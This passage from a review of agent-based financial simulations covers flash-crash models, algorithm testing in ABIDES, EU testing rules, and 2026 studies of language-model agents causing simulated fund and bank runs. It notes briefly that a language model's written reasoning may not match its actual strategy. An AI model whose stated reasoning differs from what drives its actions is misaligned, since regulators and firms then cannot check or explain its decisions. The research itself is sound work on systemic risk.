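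They also made the testable prediction that extreme price moves and clusters of turbulent days become more common as leverage rises and less common as it falls. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) supports only half of this, using a simulated exchange where traders pull the price towards their estimate of its value with adjustable strength. When that pull was weak, leverage made extreme moves much more common, but it made almost no difference to the clustering of turbulent days, which the weak pull itself caused. This is also a simulation, so it doesn't settle what happens in real markets, but it shows that there is another possible explanation of clustering besides the 2009 one.

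Another group took on the housing bubble with far more data. Geanakoplos, Axtell and colleagues (2012), in *Getting at Systemic Risk via an Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market*, gave a first report, and Axtell, Farmer and colleagues (2014), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market Bubble in Metropolitan Washington, D.C*, gave a fuller but still preliminary one. They simulated the area's households at one-tenth scale over 1997 to 2009, using records of property sales, mortgages, incomes and savings. What a household wants to spend on a house is proportional to

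income^0.56 / (taxes and upkeep + loan share × interest rate − 0.16 × last year's price rise)

where every term in the denominator is a fraction of the house price. If taxes and upkeep come to 5% and loans cover 80% of the price at 6% interest, the denominator is 9.8% when prices are flat. After a year in which prices rose by 20%, it falls to 6.6%, and the same household is willing to pay about 48% more. A cut in interest rates from 6% to 4% raises the figure by only about 20%. Price rises therefore feed on themselves, as long as banks lend enough for households to act on their wishes.

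The simulated boom reached about two-thirds of the real price rise and burst 18 to 24 months late. The number of sales was roughly right, but home ownership was not. Axtell and colleagues estimated each behaviour separately from household data and did not tune the parameters to match the price curve. In reruns of the period, holding interest rates at their 1997 level shrank the bubble somewhat, holding lending limits at their 1997 level shrank it much more, and doing both nearly removed it.

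The ranking of the two policies may well be right even though the size and timing of the boom were wrong. But the ranking depends heavily on how the modellers represent lending limits, which they took from the historical record, along with the number of homes and the monthly flow of new listings. A forecaster in 2003 would have had to predict when banks would loosen and then tighten their lending, which the model does not explain. Axtell and colleagues hoped to test the model on Boston and San Francisco, using data that had not shaped it. *Rethinking Housing with Agent-Based Models* (Goldstein, 2017) still studied the same bubble in the same city.

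### Several models of one flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the price of the E-mini S&P 500, the most heavily traded futures contract on American shares, fell by more than 5% in minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators traced the start to a program selling a large number of contracts at about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High-frequency traders, who use programs to trade many times a second, bought some of these contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. These trades counted towards the volume that set the program's selling rate. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell about 9,000 in the next, but if fast traders doubled the volume by trading with one another, it would sell about 18,000 even though no new buyer had arrived.

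Modellers soon reproduced the 2010 Flash Crash. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, filled a simulated market with agents that have no strategy and place orders at realistic rates, and concluded that their experiments confirmed the leading explanation. In *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2014), high-frequency traders cause the crashes by widening the gap between buying and selling prices and then crowding onto the selling side. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) returns to a large distressed seller, calibrated to the real one. The simulated price collapses well after the selling starts, when buy orders briefly almost vanish. The model misses the long turbulence that followed the real crash because its agents do not react to past volatility.

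*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more detailed reconstructions. It simulates a market in steps of a tenth of a second and adds a copy of the selling program. The depth of the crash depended on the program's share of volume, on how many contracts market makers would hold, and on how often traders who follow an asset's underlying value were active. More frequent trading by this last group always made the crash smaller. Raising either of the other two factors sometimes deepened the crash and sometimes reduced it, so a regulator cannot assume that each reduction in a program's share of volume makes the market safer.

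A large seller and a crowd of fast traders can each produce a sudden crash in a simulation, so reproducing the crash does not identify its cause. Researchers learned more from transaction records that identified every trader, which indicate that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The Nasdaq model relied on similar records. The selling program had no known history of doing harm before that day. A model of the crash should therefore remain stable on ordinary days with a large seller present, which would be a harder test than reproducing the crash itself.

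### Known shocks, mechanisms and onsets

The most successful forecasts in this record were about the effects of a change that had already been announced or begun. Nasdaq had already decided to move to decimal prices, and the lockdown was two months old when its effects were forecast. A company preparing to release a trading or negotiating agent also knows what it is about to change, but it knows much less about how others will respond. The voluntary closure of car factories in 2020 shows that such responses can cause large forecast errors.

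Agent-based models can show that a mechanism is sufficient to cause a crisis, but not that it was at work in a particular one. For example, Thurner and colleagues showed that crashes can occur even when every fund buys only underpriced shares and every bank limits its lending.

None of these models predicted the onset of a crisis. The leverage model suggests that this is hard because the dip in demand that starts a crash looks like any other. A modeller can hope to track how fragile the market has become, for instance through average leverage or the feedback factor of the sell-off described earlier.

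Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) come closest to a warning of a crash's onset. They used a simulation to develop indicators that they believe can reliably signal a likely flash crash about one minute ahead. Whether such an alarm is usable depends on how often it gives false alarms. Gao and colleagues cite a count of more than 18,000 miniature flash crashes in American shares between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. A market of 5,000 stocks has nearly two million stock-minutes in a day, so an alarm that was wrong in only one of every thousand quiet stock-minutes would go off falsely almost 2,000 times a day, more than a hundred times for every real event. There are at least enough small crashes to test an alarm on, whereas the crash of 2010 is a single event.

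The published record probably looks better than the full one, because researchers have little reason to publish a forecast that failed. Pichler and colleagues cite six other teams that modelled the pandemic's spread between industries in its first months. If all seven teams had forecast the same quantity, and each had an independent 10% chance of coming within a point of the true value by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 52%. Their own forecast is less open to this doubt than most, since they released it before the result and later published its misses. The successes are also not independent, since Farmer co-authored the lockdown, leverage and housing models. Banks and investment firms that use such models seldom publish how they performed. Medical researchers reduce selective publication by registering trials before they start, and modellers could register dated forecasts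 in the same way.

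## Testing a trading algorithm in a simulated market

A firm testing a new trading algorithm has the algorithm and detailed records of other traders' past orders, but those traders were not responding to the new algorithm when they placed them.

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. A limit order names the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book until someone meets it. A market order takes the best prices available at once. The exchange fills the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid price. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give this example:

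| Shares wanted | Bid | Offer | Shares for sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

### Replay, assumed impact and interaction

Suppose the algorithm tries to buy 600 shares. The crudest test replays the day's prices and fills the whole order at the mid price, about $585.64. On the real exchange, a market order of that size would use up the first three offers, at an average price of $586.01. A better replay feeds the recorded orders one by one into a copy of the exchange's matching program. The algorithm's order then uses up recorded offers, so its first purchase is priced correctly.

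The replay can become unrealistic at the next recorded message. The best offer is now $586.89, but a seller on the original day might have seen a best offer of $585.94 and then offered 200 more shares at $585.95. In the replay, that offer would arrive unchanged, and the price would drop almost back to where it was. A real seller who saw $586.89 would probably have asked for much more. If recorded sellers refill the book at the old prices, the algorithm can buy a second 600 shares for $586.01 each. If real sellers had raised their offers by 40 cents, the second purchase would have cost $240 more. Balch and colleagues warn that a program trained on replays may learn to exploit price histories that would not have happened with the program in the market.

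A second method adds an assumed price impact to the replay. A common formula estimates the cost of a trade, as a fraction of the price, at about half the spread plus σ√(Q/V), where σ is the daily volatility, Q the size of the order and V the day's volume. With a volatility of 2% and a volume of 1.5 million shares, an order to buy 600 shares should cost 54 cents per share above the mid price (31 cents for half the spread and 23 cents for impact), compared with 37 cents in the example book. Balch and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't account for how the trader executes the order, so 600 shares bought at once and 600 spread over the day cost the same. The recorded traders still do not react to the order.

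This is a serious gap when testing for systemic failures. In the sell-off example, one mistaken sale could bring down the market. But if a tester replays a calm day and adds that sale, the price dips by 0.01% and no other trader sells in response. Recorded traders add nothing to the feedback factor, however strongly the real traders would have reacted.

The third method builds a market out of programs that react to the algorithm being tested, but it lacks the real traders' orders that a replay contains.

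### Inside ABIDES

*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes an open-source discrete-event simulator of this third kind, which can run tens of thousands of trading agents. Every message between agents goes into one queue, sorted by delivery time. The program takes the earliest message, moves the clock to its delivery time and hands it to the recipient. If the recipient is still busy, the message goes back into the queue until the agent is free. Nothing happens between events, so the simulator can keep time to the nanosecond without computing every nanosecond.

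Computing time and latency determine which agent reaches the exchange first. Latency is the time a message takes to travel, and the modeller sets it for each pair of agents. If a trader needs 2 milliseconds to decide and its order needs half a millisecond to travel, the order arrives 2.5 milliseconds after the trader woke up. A faster rival may have taken the shares by then. Byrd and colleagues argue that the simulation therefore needs no separate formula for slippage, the gap between the price a trader saw and the price it got.

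The delays matter a good deal for language-model agents. In the hour of real trading that Balch and colleagues replayed, traders sent 41,554 new limit orders, about 11.5 a second. An agent that needs 7 seconds per call, as the language model in the segregation experiment did, would act on an order book missing about 80 new orders.

The exchange is an agent with no special privileges. It keeps the order books and answers messages modelled on Nasdaq's protocols. The other agents are mostly background traders, which supply a market for the algorithm under test. Many simulators use "zero-intelligence" traders, which place largely random orders around an estimate of what the share is worth. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (Byrd, 2019) gives an example. A trader that owns one share thinks the stock is worth $100, but values a second share at only $99.80. It draws a random profit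 target of 25 cents and so bids $99.55. If it will settle for half the target when it can trade at once, it will instead accept any existing offer to sell at $99.67 or less.

ABIDES can also run the same trading day twice, with and without one order, which is impossible in a real market. Each agent has its own stream of random numbers, so the extra order cannot change the other agents' streams, and any difference between the two runs comes from the order.

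### The same question in both kinds of market

Balch and colleagues used ABIDES both ways, to see what a single large order does to the price.

Each run of the replay added one market order, for twice the number of shares available at the best price, to an hour of recorded messages (86,615 in all). The runs tested purchases and sales separately, each at 100 moments five seconds apart. A further 160 runs varied the order from half to ten times the shares at the best price. The mid price jumped and then drifted back. After sales it returned to the path it would have taken without the order, but after purchases it moved back more slowly and had not settled within a minute. Larger orders moved the price further and for longer. A purchase of half the shares at the best price lowered the mid price slightly, which looks like an artefact of the replay.

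The interactive market had 100 zero-intelligence traders and ran for 1,000 time steps. At step 200, the test agent bought or sold everything on offer within 1% of the best price. Balch and colleagues ran 100 pairs of simulations, with the order in one run of each pair and not in the other. After the order, the price moved and then settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

They offer three reasons. First, the order emptied part of the order book, though only briefly, since these traders cancel and replace their orders whenever they return. Second, the traders' holdings had changed, which changed how much each valued one more share. Third, some traders accept the going price instead of holding out for their own, so a shift in the quotes affects the prices they trade at.

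Balch and colleagues note that a lasting effect agrees better with existing models of price impact, but they do not say which result is more accurate, because nobody can observe the real market both with and without the order. The two tests also differ in ways other than whether traders react. They used different rules for order size, one used a real stock and the other an invented one, and the researchers assumed that a time step represented 100 milliseconds. The sizes of the two effects are therefore not comparable, though the difference in shape probably comes from the traders' reactions.

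A simulated market may reproduce the right shape of price impact for the wrong reason. Economists often explain lasting impact by saying that other traders suspect a large buyer knows something and raise their own estimates. Zero-intelligence traders don't make this inference, and their prices stay up because their holdings changed. This is the problem of equifinality again, and it matters if an algorithm under test tries to hide its intentions, because no trader in this market tries to infer them.

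### How realistic are the simulated traders?

ABIDES closely resembles a real exchange in how it prioritises orders, formats messages and handles timing, though in 2019 it still lacked the auction that opens the trading day. It is much harder to confirm that its simulated traders behave like real ones.

Byrd and colleagues compared the prices produced by 100 background traders with real prices on two historical days and found a close match. But those traders received noisy readings of the historical prices as the day went on, so a good match was almost guaranteed. A better test would withhold the history and check whether the simulated prices still had the stylised facts (typical statistical patterns) of real ones. Other agent-based markets have passed that test, according to Balch and colleagues, but it is still a weak one.

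Modellers also add some of the realism by hand. Simulators of this kind give each stock a "fundamental value", a series of numbers that the simulated traders see imperfectly. Byrd writes that simpler versions of this series look little like a day of real trading, and that modellers add occasional large jumps to represent news. If extreme moves then appear in the simulated prices, at least some of them come from those added jumps.

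The modeller fixes a share's underlying value in advance, and no trade can change it. In a real panic, people can take a falling price as a sign that a share is worth less. Simulated traders keep relying on the fixed value and buy when the price falls below it. This kind of simulated market is therefore likely to be calmer than a real one, so a safety test run in it could understate the risk.

One result in the ABIDES paper shows how such a market can make a strategy look better than it is. Byrd and colleagues had an agent place one large order for IBM shares at 10 a.m. on a simulated 30 September 2008 and then stop trading. Its average profit rose from $2,633 for the smallest order to $12,502 for the largest, which they attribute to the purchase pushing up the price. These profits were unrealized and depended on a price that the agent's own order had raised.

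### Scores that stay the same under manipulation

None of this says how well a language model trades. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, tested that with historical cryptocurrency prices in four versions:

- the clean record;
- a noisy one, with random price errors of about 2% and bursts of three times the normal volume;
- a mixed one, with altered trends and false breakouts, where the price seems to escape its usual range and falls back;
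- an adversarial one, with false signals aimed at popular chart-reading rules.

The score, from 0 to 100, combines the total return, the return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and a penalty for the largest drop from a peak. In the options part of the benchmark, by contrast, a language model grades much of the work. When Yuan and colleagues had three different models grade the same answers from GPT-5.2, its options score varied by 6.4 points and its cryptocurrency score by only 0.3.

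| Model | Clean | Noisy | Mixed | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Seven of 12 models, from four companies, scored about 33 on every version and varied by less than two points. (The abstract gives eight of 13, apparently because it counts one model a second time with extended reasoning, which raised its cryptocurrency score by only 0.3.) Yuan and colleagues infer from the scores that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held, but they do not report a count of trades. Very little trading seems more likely, because a holder's returns should have moved at least a little when the trends changed. An agent that never trades earns and loses nothing whatever the prices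 do, so manipulation cannot affect its score, and a stable score is not evidence that it trades robustly.

Gemma3-27B scored highest on clean prices but lost 28.5 points when noise was added. GPT-4o did better under manipulation than without it. Both results could be luck, since each model had a single run on six trading tasks. Three models, including GPT-5.2, scored near 47 throughout, which may be real resilience or another fixed habit that happened to score well.

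Testers can check for inaction with little effort by recording how often each agent trades and how much it holds, and by scoring two dummy agents alongside it, one that never trades and one that buys and holds. Inaction matters even more when many agents share a simulated market. An agent that never sells adds nothing to the feedback factor, so a market full of such agents will survive any shock. That result doesn't show whether the market would survive after an update makes the same agents trade.

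TraderBench replays price data with a model of slippage. The manipulation is built into that data before the test starts, so no simulated manipulator adapts to the agent.

### What European law requires

MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, has detailed rules on this testing, one set for firms and one for trading venues such as exchanges. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to set up test methods before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm, and to test away from the live market. A firm may use its own simulator or someone else's, but it stays responsible for the result.

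The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which covers trading venues, distinguishes two tests. The first is a conformance test, which members must run on the venue's own facilities to check that their programs can send, change and cancel orders correctly. The second is for disorderly trading. Before deployment, each member must certify that it has tested its algorithm to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly conditions, and must explain how. The venue must offer either a simulator that reproduces live market conditions, including disorderly ones, "as realistically as possible", or test symbols, which are dummy securities for practice trading.

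The preamble weakens this rule considerably. Members need not use the venue's simulator, and the venue need not check whether their tests were adequate or what the results were. A firm could satisfy the rule by testing its algorithm on a replay of recorded market data, in which other traders cannot react to what the algorithm does.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), issued non-binding guidance on when a firm must retest an algorithm. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk, such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Firms' systems should be able to handle twice their highest trading volume of the past six months.

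ESMA's briefing covers AI only briefly. Neither MiFID II nor the firms' regulation mentions AI specifically, so ESMA recommends that firms cover it in their yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Explaining this will be hard for a firm whose agent is a language model, because the model's written reasoning may not match its actual strategy.

Several of these rules come close to a test of how different firms' algorithms behave together, but none of them requires one before release.

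| Requirement | What it examines | Are other firms' algorithms present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformance test | Whether one program communicates correctly with the venue | Not required |
| Disorderly-trading test | How one algorithm reacts to disorderly conditions | Not required |
| Firm's stress test | Whether the firm's systems cope with heavy volume | Not required |
| Venue's stress test | Whether the venue's systems withstand heavy traffic and faults | Only as simulated activity |
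| Live monitoring | Members' orders, singly and added together | Yes, after release |

The venue's stress test simulates the activity of all members to check whether computers and connections fail. The venue could pass even if prices collapsed during the test, as long as every message got through. Several firms' algorithms might interact through test symbols if the firms happened to practise on the same dummy security at the same time.

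These rules are better suited to catching a fault inside one firm, such as the software error that cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012. Each agent in the sell-off example could pass them all, because it sends a valid order, sells once and keeps working in a falling market. ESMA's definition of a material change also does not include changes at other firms. If a competitor replaces its algorithm, the other firms' certificates remain valid even though the market they tested against has changed.

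The law does require supervision of the live market. Venues must monitor their members' combined orders, raise alerts within five seconds and be able to halt trading. A halt can stop a cascade after it has begun. ABIDES could already be used to look for cascades before they happen, since any number of different algorithms can trade on its simulated exchange, but firms would have to hand over their programs or something that behaves like them.

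## Simulated runs and sell-offs among many AI agents

Researchers can put many AI agents into a simulated fund, bank or market where each can gain by leaving first, and see whether they rush out together. This doesn't require firms' own trading programs. Three studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, language-model agents stayed in a sound fund while simpler learning programs left it. In the second, language-model agents brought down most of the banks that held their money. In the third, market-wide sell-offs were no worse when most agents relied on the same model.

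### A fund that investors can leave

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a mutual fund whose investors are AI agents in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin. Each agent either redeems its shares now for a small, certain payoff or stays invested. Staying can pay more, but the payoff depends on the state of the economy and on how many others redeem.

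Suppose, as a made-up example, that redeeming pays an investor 1 and staying pays R − s, where R measures the health of the economy and s is the share of other investors who redeem. If R is below 1, a rational investor redeems whatever the others do. If R is above 2, a rational investor stays, because staying pays more than 1 even if all the others redeem. Between 1 and 2, the best choice depends on how many others the investor expects to redeem. At R = 1.4, staying is better if the investor expects fewer than 40% of the others to redeem. "All stay" and "all redeem" are then both equilibria (no investor gains by deviating alone), and theory doesn't determine which will occur. Anand and colleagues judged their agents against two cut-offs of this kind.

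One group of investors used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. In its simplest version, the program keeps an estimate Q of what each action pays. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After each try it updates the estimate:

Q ← Q + a × (payoff − Q)

Here a is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one experience counts. The program doesn't reason about the fund or the other investors.

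All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive a full exit. Anand and colleagues blame the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.2, while redeeming always pays 1. If an investor correctly values staying at 1.2 and has a learning rate of 0.5, one default cuts its estimate to 0.6. It then redeems, which gives it no new information about staying. In their working paper, *Ex Machina* (2026), the same researchers link the excess redemptions to this default risk. Other studies have found pricing algorithms that learn to collude for mutual gain, but these investors coordinated on an outcome that hurt them all.

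The language-model investors never redeemed when the economy was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, they disagreed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. The researchers used a language model to sort the investors' written reasoning by what each expected the others to do. These expectations diverged only in the middle range, where the prompt gave no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another. An experiment that changed the information provides better evidence than the written reasoning.

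Each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy. In theory, these readings remove the ambiguity. An investor with a reading just above the lower cut-off knows that many others have worse readings and will leave, so it leaves too. That gives investors with slightly better readings a reason to leave, and the reasoning repeats for higher and higher readings. The same reasoning works downwards from the upper cut-off, and the two chains of reasoning meet at a single switching point. In the example, an investor at that point expects half the others to leave, which puts the switching point at R = 1.5.

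The language models converged in their expectations and took the same action, while the Q-learning investors did not respond. But acting alike does not always help investors. At R = 1.4 in the example, they would now all leave with 1 each when they could all have had 1.4.

### A bank with 15 copies of one depositor

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) built three multi-round games in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. In the bank game, 15 depositors hold 15 units in total. The bank has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying for all 12 rounds pays 1.114 if the bank survives. In the debt game, eight lenders decide in turn whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets mature later. In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers must pledge 14 units within nine rounds and forgo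 interest while they wait.

Seven models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Copies of one model filled every role in a game, and each model played each version five times. No prompt included an instruction to cause trouble, but 27 of 35 banks and 29 of 35 borrowers failed, and 8 of 35 crowdfunding projects never launched. A model's results in one game poorly predicted its results in another. DeepSeek's depositors kept all five banks from failing, but its lenders bankrupted all five borrowers. With Claude Sonnet 5, every bank failed and three of the five borrowers survived.

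Withdrawing can be a reasonable choice in this game. The bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units, because each early sale destroys more value than the bank saves in promised interest. If it fails just past that point, the remaining depositors get about 0.84 per unit. Staying therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the bank has more than about a 59% chance of surviving.

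The design probably adds to the failures. Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the program draws the action at random. Depositors don't know how many rounds there are, and withdrawn money cannot be redeposited. If every depositor reports only 10% each round, 72% of the money will leave in 12 rounds on average. The bank survives on average only if the figure stays below about 7%. Fu and colleagues list a version in which depositors choose directly as a further check. The prompt also includes a reminder to every depositor that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". The program could also understate withdrawals, since it treats an unreadable reply as a decision to stay.

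The researchers then tried three ways for participants to commit to staying. The program enforced all three, but the two unpaid kinds let participants leave after a notice period.

| Arrangement | Banks that survived, of 35 | Borrowers that survived, of 35 | Projects launched, of 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| The bank, borrower or founder pays for promises | 19 | 18 | 34 |
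| The same party asks for unpaid promises | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Participants form their own coalition | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Paying for promises worked least well in the bank and debt games, partly because the promised payments counted as new debts. Coalitions gave the highest total payoff in the bank and crowdfunding games, and unpaid promises gave the highest in the debt game. How well the remedies worked also depended on the model. Even with coalitions available, the two GPT-5.6 models lost nine of their ten banks.

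Fu and colleagues argue that early commitments build confidence. Games in which participants committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. In the bank game, much of the effect is arithmetic, because if depositors lock in about 43% of the money without payment, the rest is too little to make the bank insolvent, whatever the others believe. There is also some sign of confidence. Uncommitted depositors reported a withdrawal probability of about 20% when there was a coalition, but the figure rose towards 53% without one. Even so, withdrawals at 20% a round would break the bank in about four rounds if nobody were locked in. The arrangements also gave agents fresher information than the baseline did, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the commitments.

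The 77% failure rate is not an estimate for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose settings in which both survival and collapse were possible, and the simulation has no deposit insurance. Each model also played only five games, so a model that lost all five could still have a true survival rate of up to 43%. But banks were still fragile when four of the models played with higher asset returns and more cash, with only 3 of 20 surviving without help.

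### Wealth managers that share a model

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, simulates AI agents that manage clients' savings. The agents follow rules and are not language models, but measurements of real models determine how similar their opinions are. Each agent forms views on 20 American stocks, trades on them when its client opens the app, and runs a daily risk check. Half the agents cut their holdings when the market becomes turbulent, and 30% halve theirs once the client has lost 15%. Real returns from 1990 to 2022 supply the background price movements, and the agents' trades also move prices.

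The theory behind the model has the same feedback factor as the earlier sell-off among agents with price thresholds. Kohli writes it as

κ = π × ε × α × λ / D

where α is the share of the market that agents manage and π the fraction of that money under an automatic selling rule. The rule sells ε per unit of price fall, and λ / D is the price fall that a unit of selling causes. As before, an initial fall ends up 1 / (1 − κ) times as large. Suppose agents manage 10% of the market, half of that money is under a rule that sells 2% for every 1% fall, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. Then κ = 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and every fall doubles. If the agents' share reached 20%, κ would be 1 and the fall would have no limit.

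The full model has no such tipping point at realistic settings. It assumes the same square-root price impact as the earlier trading-cost formula, so each additional sale moves the price less than the one before and cascades fade. Even when Kohli dropped this assumption and applied the selling rules to every agent, the estimated κ reached only 0.06. Kohli's fragility index predicted losses in the simulated markets just as well without κ.

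This reassuring result depends on buyers staying in the market. In one check, Kohli let trades move prices more in turbulent times, as they would if buyers withdrew. The market held when this effect could at most double, but one of three simulated economies collapsed when it could triple. A company relying on the model would need to know which limit is closer to a real panic.

The agents still made bad weeks worse. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, their trading lowered the market by at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of it and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These losses were roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times those caused by automated advisers that had the same views and reviewed each client monthly. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator watching only volatility would miss the problem. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the crash became 8.6 percentage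 points deeper. The 2008 crash did not deepen, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

Kohli used two measurements to decide how alike the agents' opinions should be. One chatbot provider had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that language-model traders make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger in more capable models. Kohli takes from their work that about 48% of the variation in one model's views is common to all models. If 40% of each agent's opinion reflects its own client, the average view of millions of agents varies as much as the average view of about two independent investors. Even with an unlimited number of providers, the equivalent would be only 3.5 investors.

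Even so, replacing this provider market with ten equal providers had no measurable effect on the worst sell-offs. An agent that has a low opinion of one stock usually buys another, so shared opinions move money between stocks. Selling across the whole market comes from the risk rules, which react to the same turbulence whichever model the agent uses. Giving agents different rule settings reduced the worst falls by 52%, and spreading large sales over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on the agents' daily trading reduced them by 63%.

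Kohli fed false bad news to all the agents on one provider. The market fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the concentration of agents on one provider made almost no difference. Kohli also argues that concentration causes crowding in individual stocks, but the evidence is weak, since splitting agents equally among ten providers reduced the resulting price distortions by at most about 5%.

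### Tracing the differences

| Agents | What they react to | Result | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning investors (Anand and colleagues) | Their own past payoffs | All leave a sound fund | Private readings did not |
| Language-model investors (Anand and colleagues) | The economy, and expectations about others | They disagree in the middle range | Private readings |
| Language-model depositors (Fu and colleagues) | The bank's finances and last round's withdrawals | 27 of 35 banks fail | Binding promises |
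| Rule-based wealth managers (Kohli) | Prices and turbulence | Larger sell-offs as adoption grows | Varied rules, slower sales, trading caps |

Only the fund study isolates the effect of architecture, because it put both kinds of agent into the same game. Models of broadly the same architecture can also differ. In the bank game, DeepSeek's banks all survived and GPT-5.6 Sol's all failed under identical prompts.

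The two studies of language models conflict less than they seem to. The simulated bank cannot survive if everybody leaves, so it corresponds to the middle range of the fund game, where language models also disagreed. But the bank game has multiple rounds and everyone sees the outflow, so when a few depositors leave at first, the rest have a better reason to follow. Disagreement that only made the fund's redemptions unpredictable can therefore be enough to start a run on the bank.

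Noise had opposite effects because the rules differed. In the fund, a noisy reading contains information about the economy and determines whether an agent stays or leaves. Kohli also added random noise to each agent's opinions, but this noise contained no information and the agents traded on it. At the highest noise setting, trading rose more than tenfold and the worst sell-offs became 12% larger.

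The studies disagree about the danger of shared models because their agents make different decisions. A depositor can only stay or leave, so 15 copies of a model quick to withdraw endanger the bank. Kohli's agents mostly choose between stocks, so concentration matters only when bad news leads one provider's agents to sell stocks across the whole market. Kohli's rule-based simulation cannot show whether real language models would give millions of clients the same advice to sell everything. None of the three studies mixed different language models in one game, so they don't show whether a minority of agents less prone to withdraw could stop a run.

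### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study language models that make investment decisions. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and rule-based managers will face the same controlled conditions. The project examines how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

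The comparison could fill a gap, because Kohli simulated only rule-based agents and Fu and colleagues reported results only for language models. BIS also wants to study amplification under stress and to try interventions. It promises a proof of concept and a report on the simulator's design, the experimental framework, the agents' behaviour and topics for further research. In its last update, on 4 June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results. The project covers portfolio allocation, so it will not directly test bank runs or the order-by-order trading that order-book simulators reproduce.

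The Bank of England had described similar work two months earlier, after the British parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Bank was working with international counterparts on simulations to find out when AI traders would herd and amplify a crisis. The work could also explore how agents' objectives "should best take account of public policy objectives". That remedy would be difficult, because a rule that makes an agent keep its assets in a falling market may protect the market at its client's expense. Varying the rules, as Kohli proposes, at least leaves every client with some limit on losses.

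### How much freedom financial firms give agents

Few firms yet give agents the freedom that these simulations assume. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, 80% of respondents had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments. The detailed findings come from 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms, and the results do not represent the whole sector (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

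JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times.

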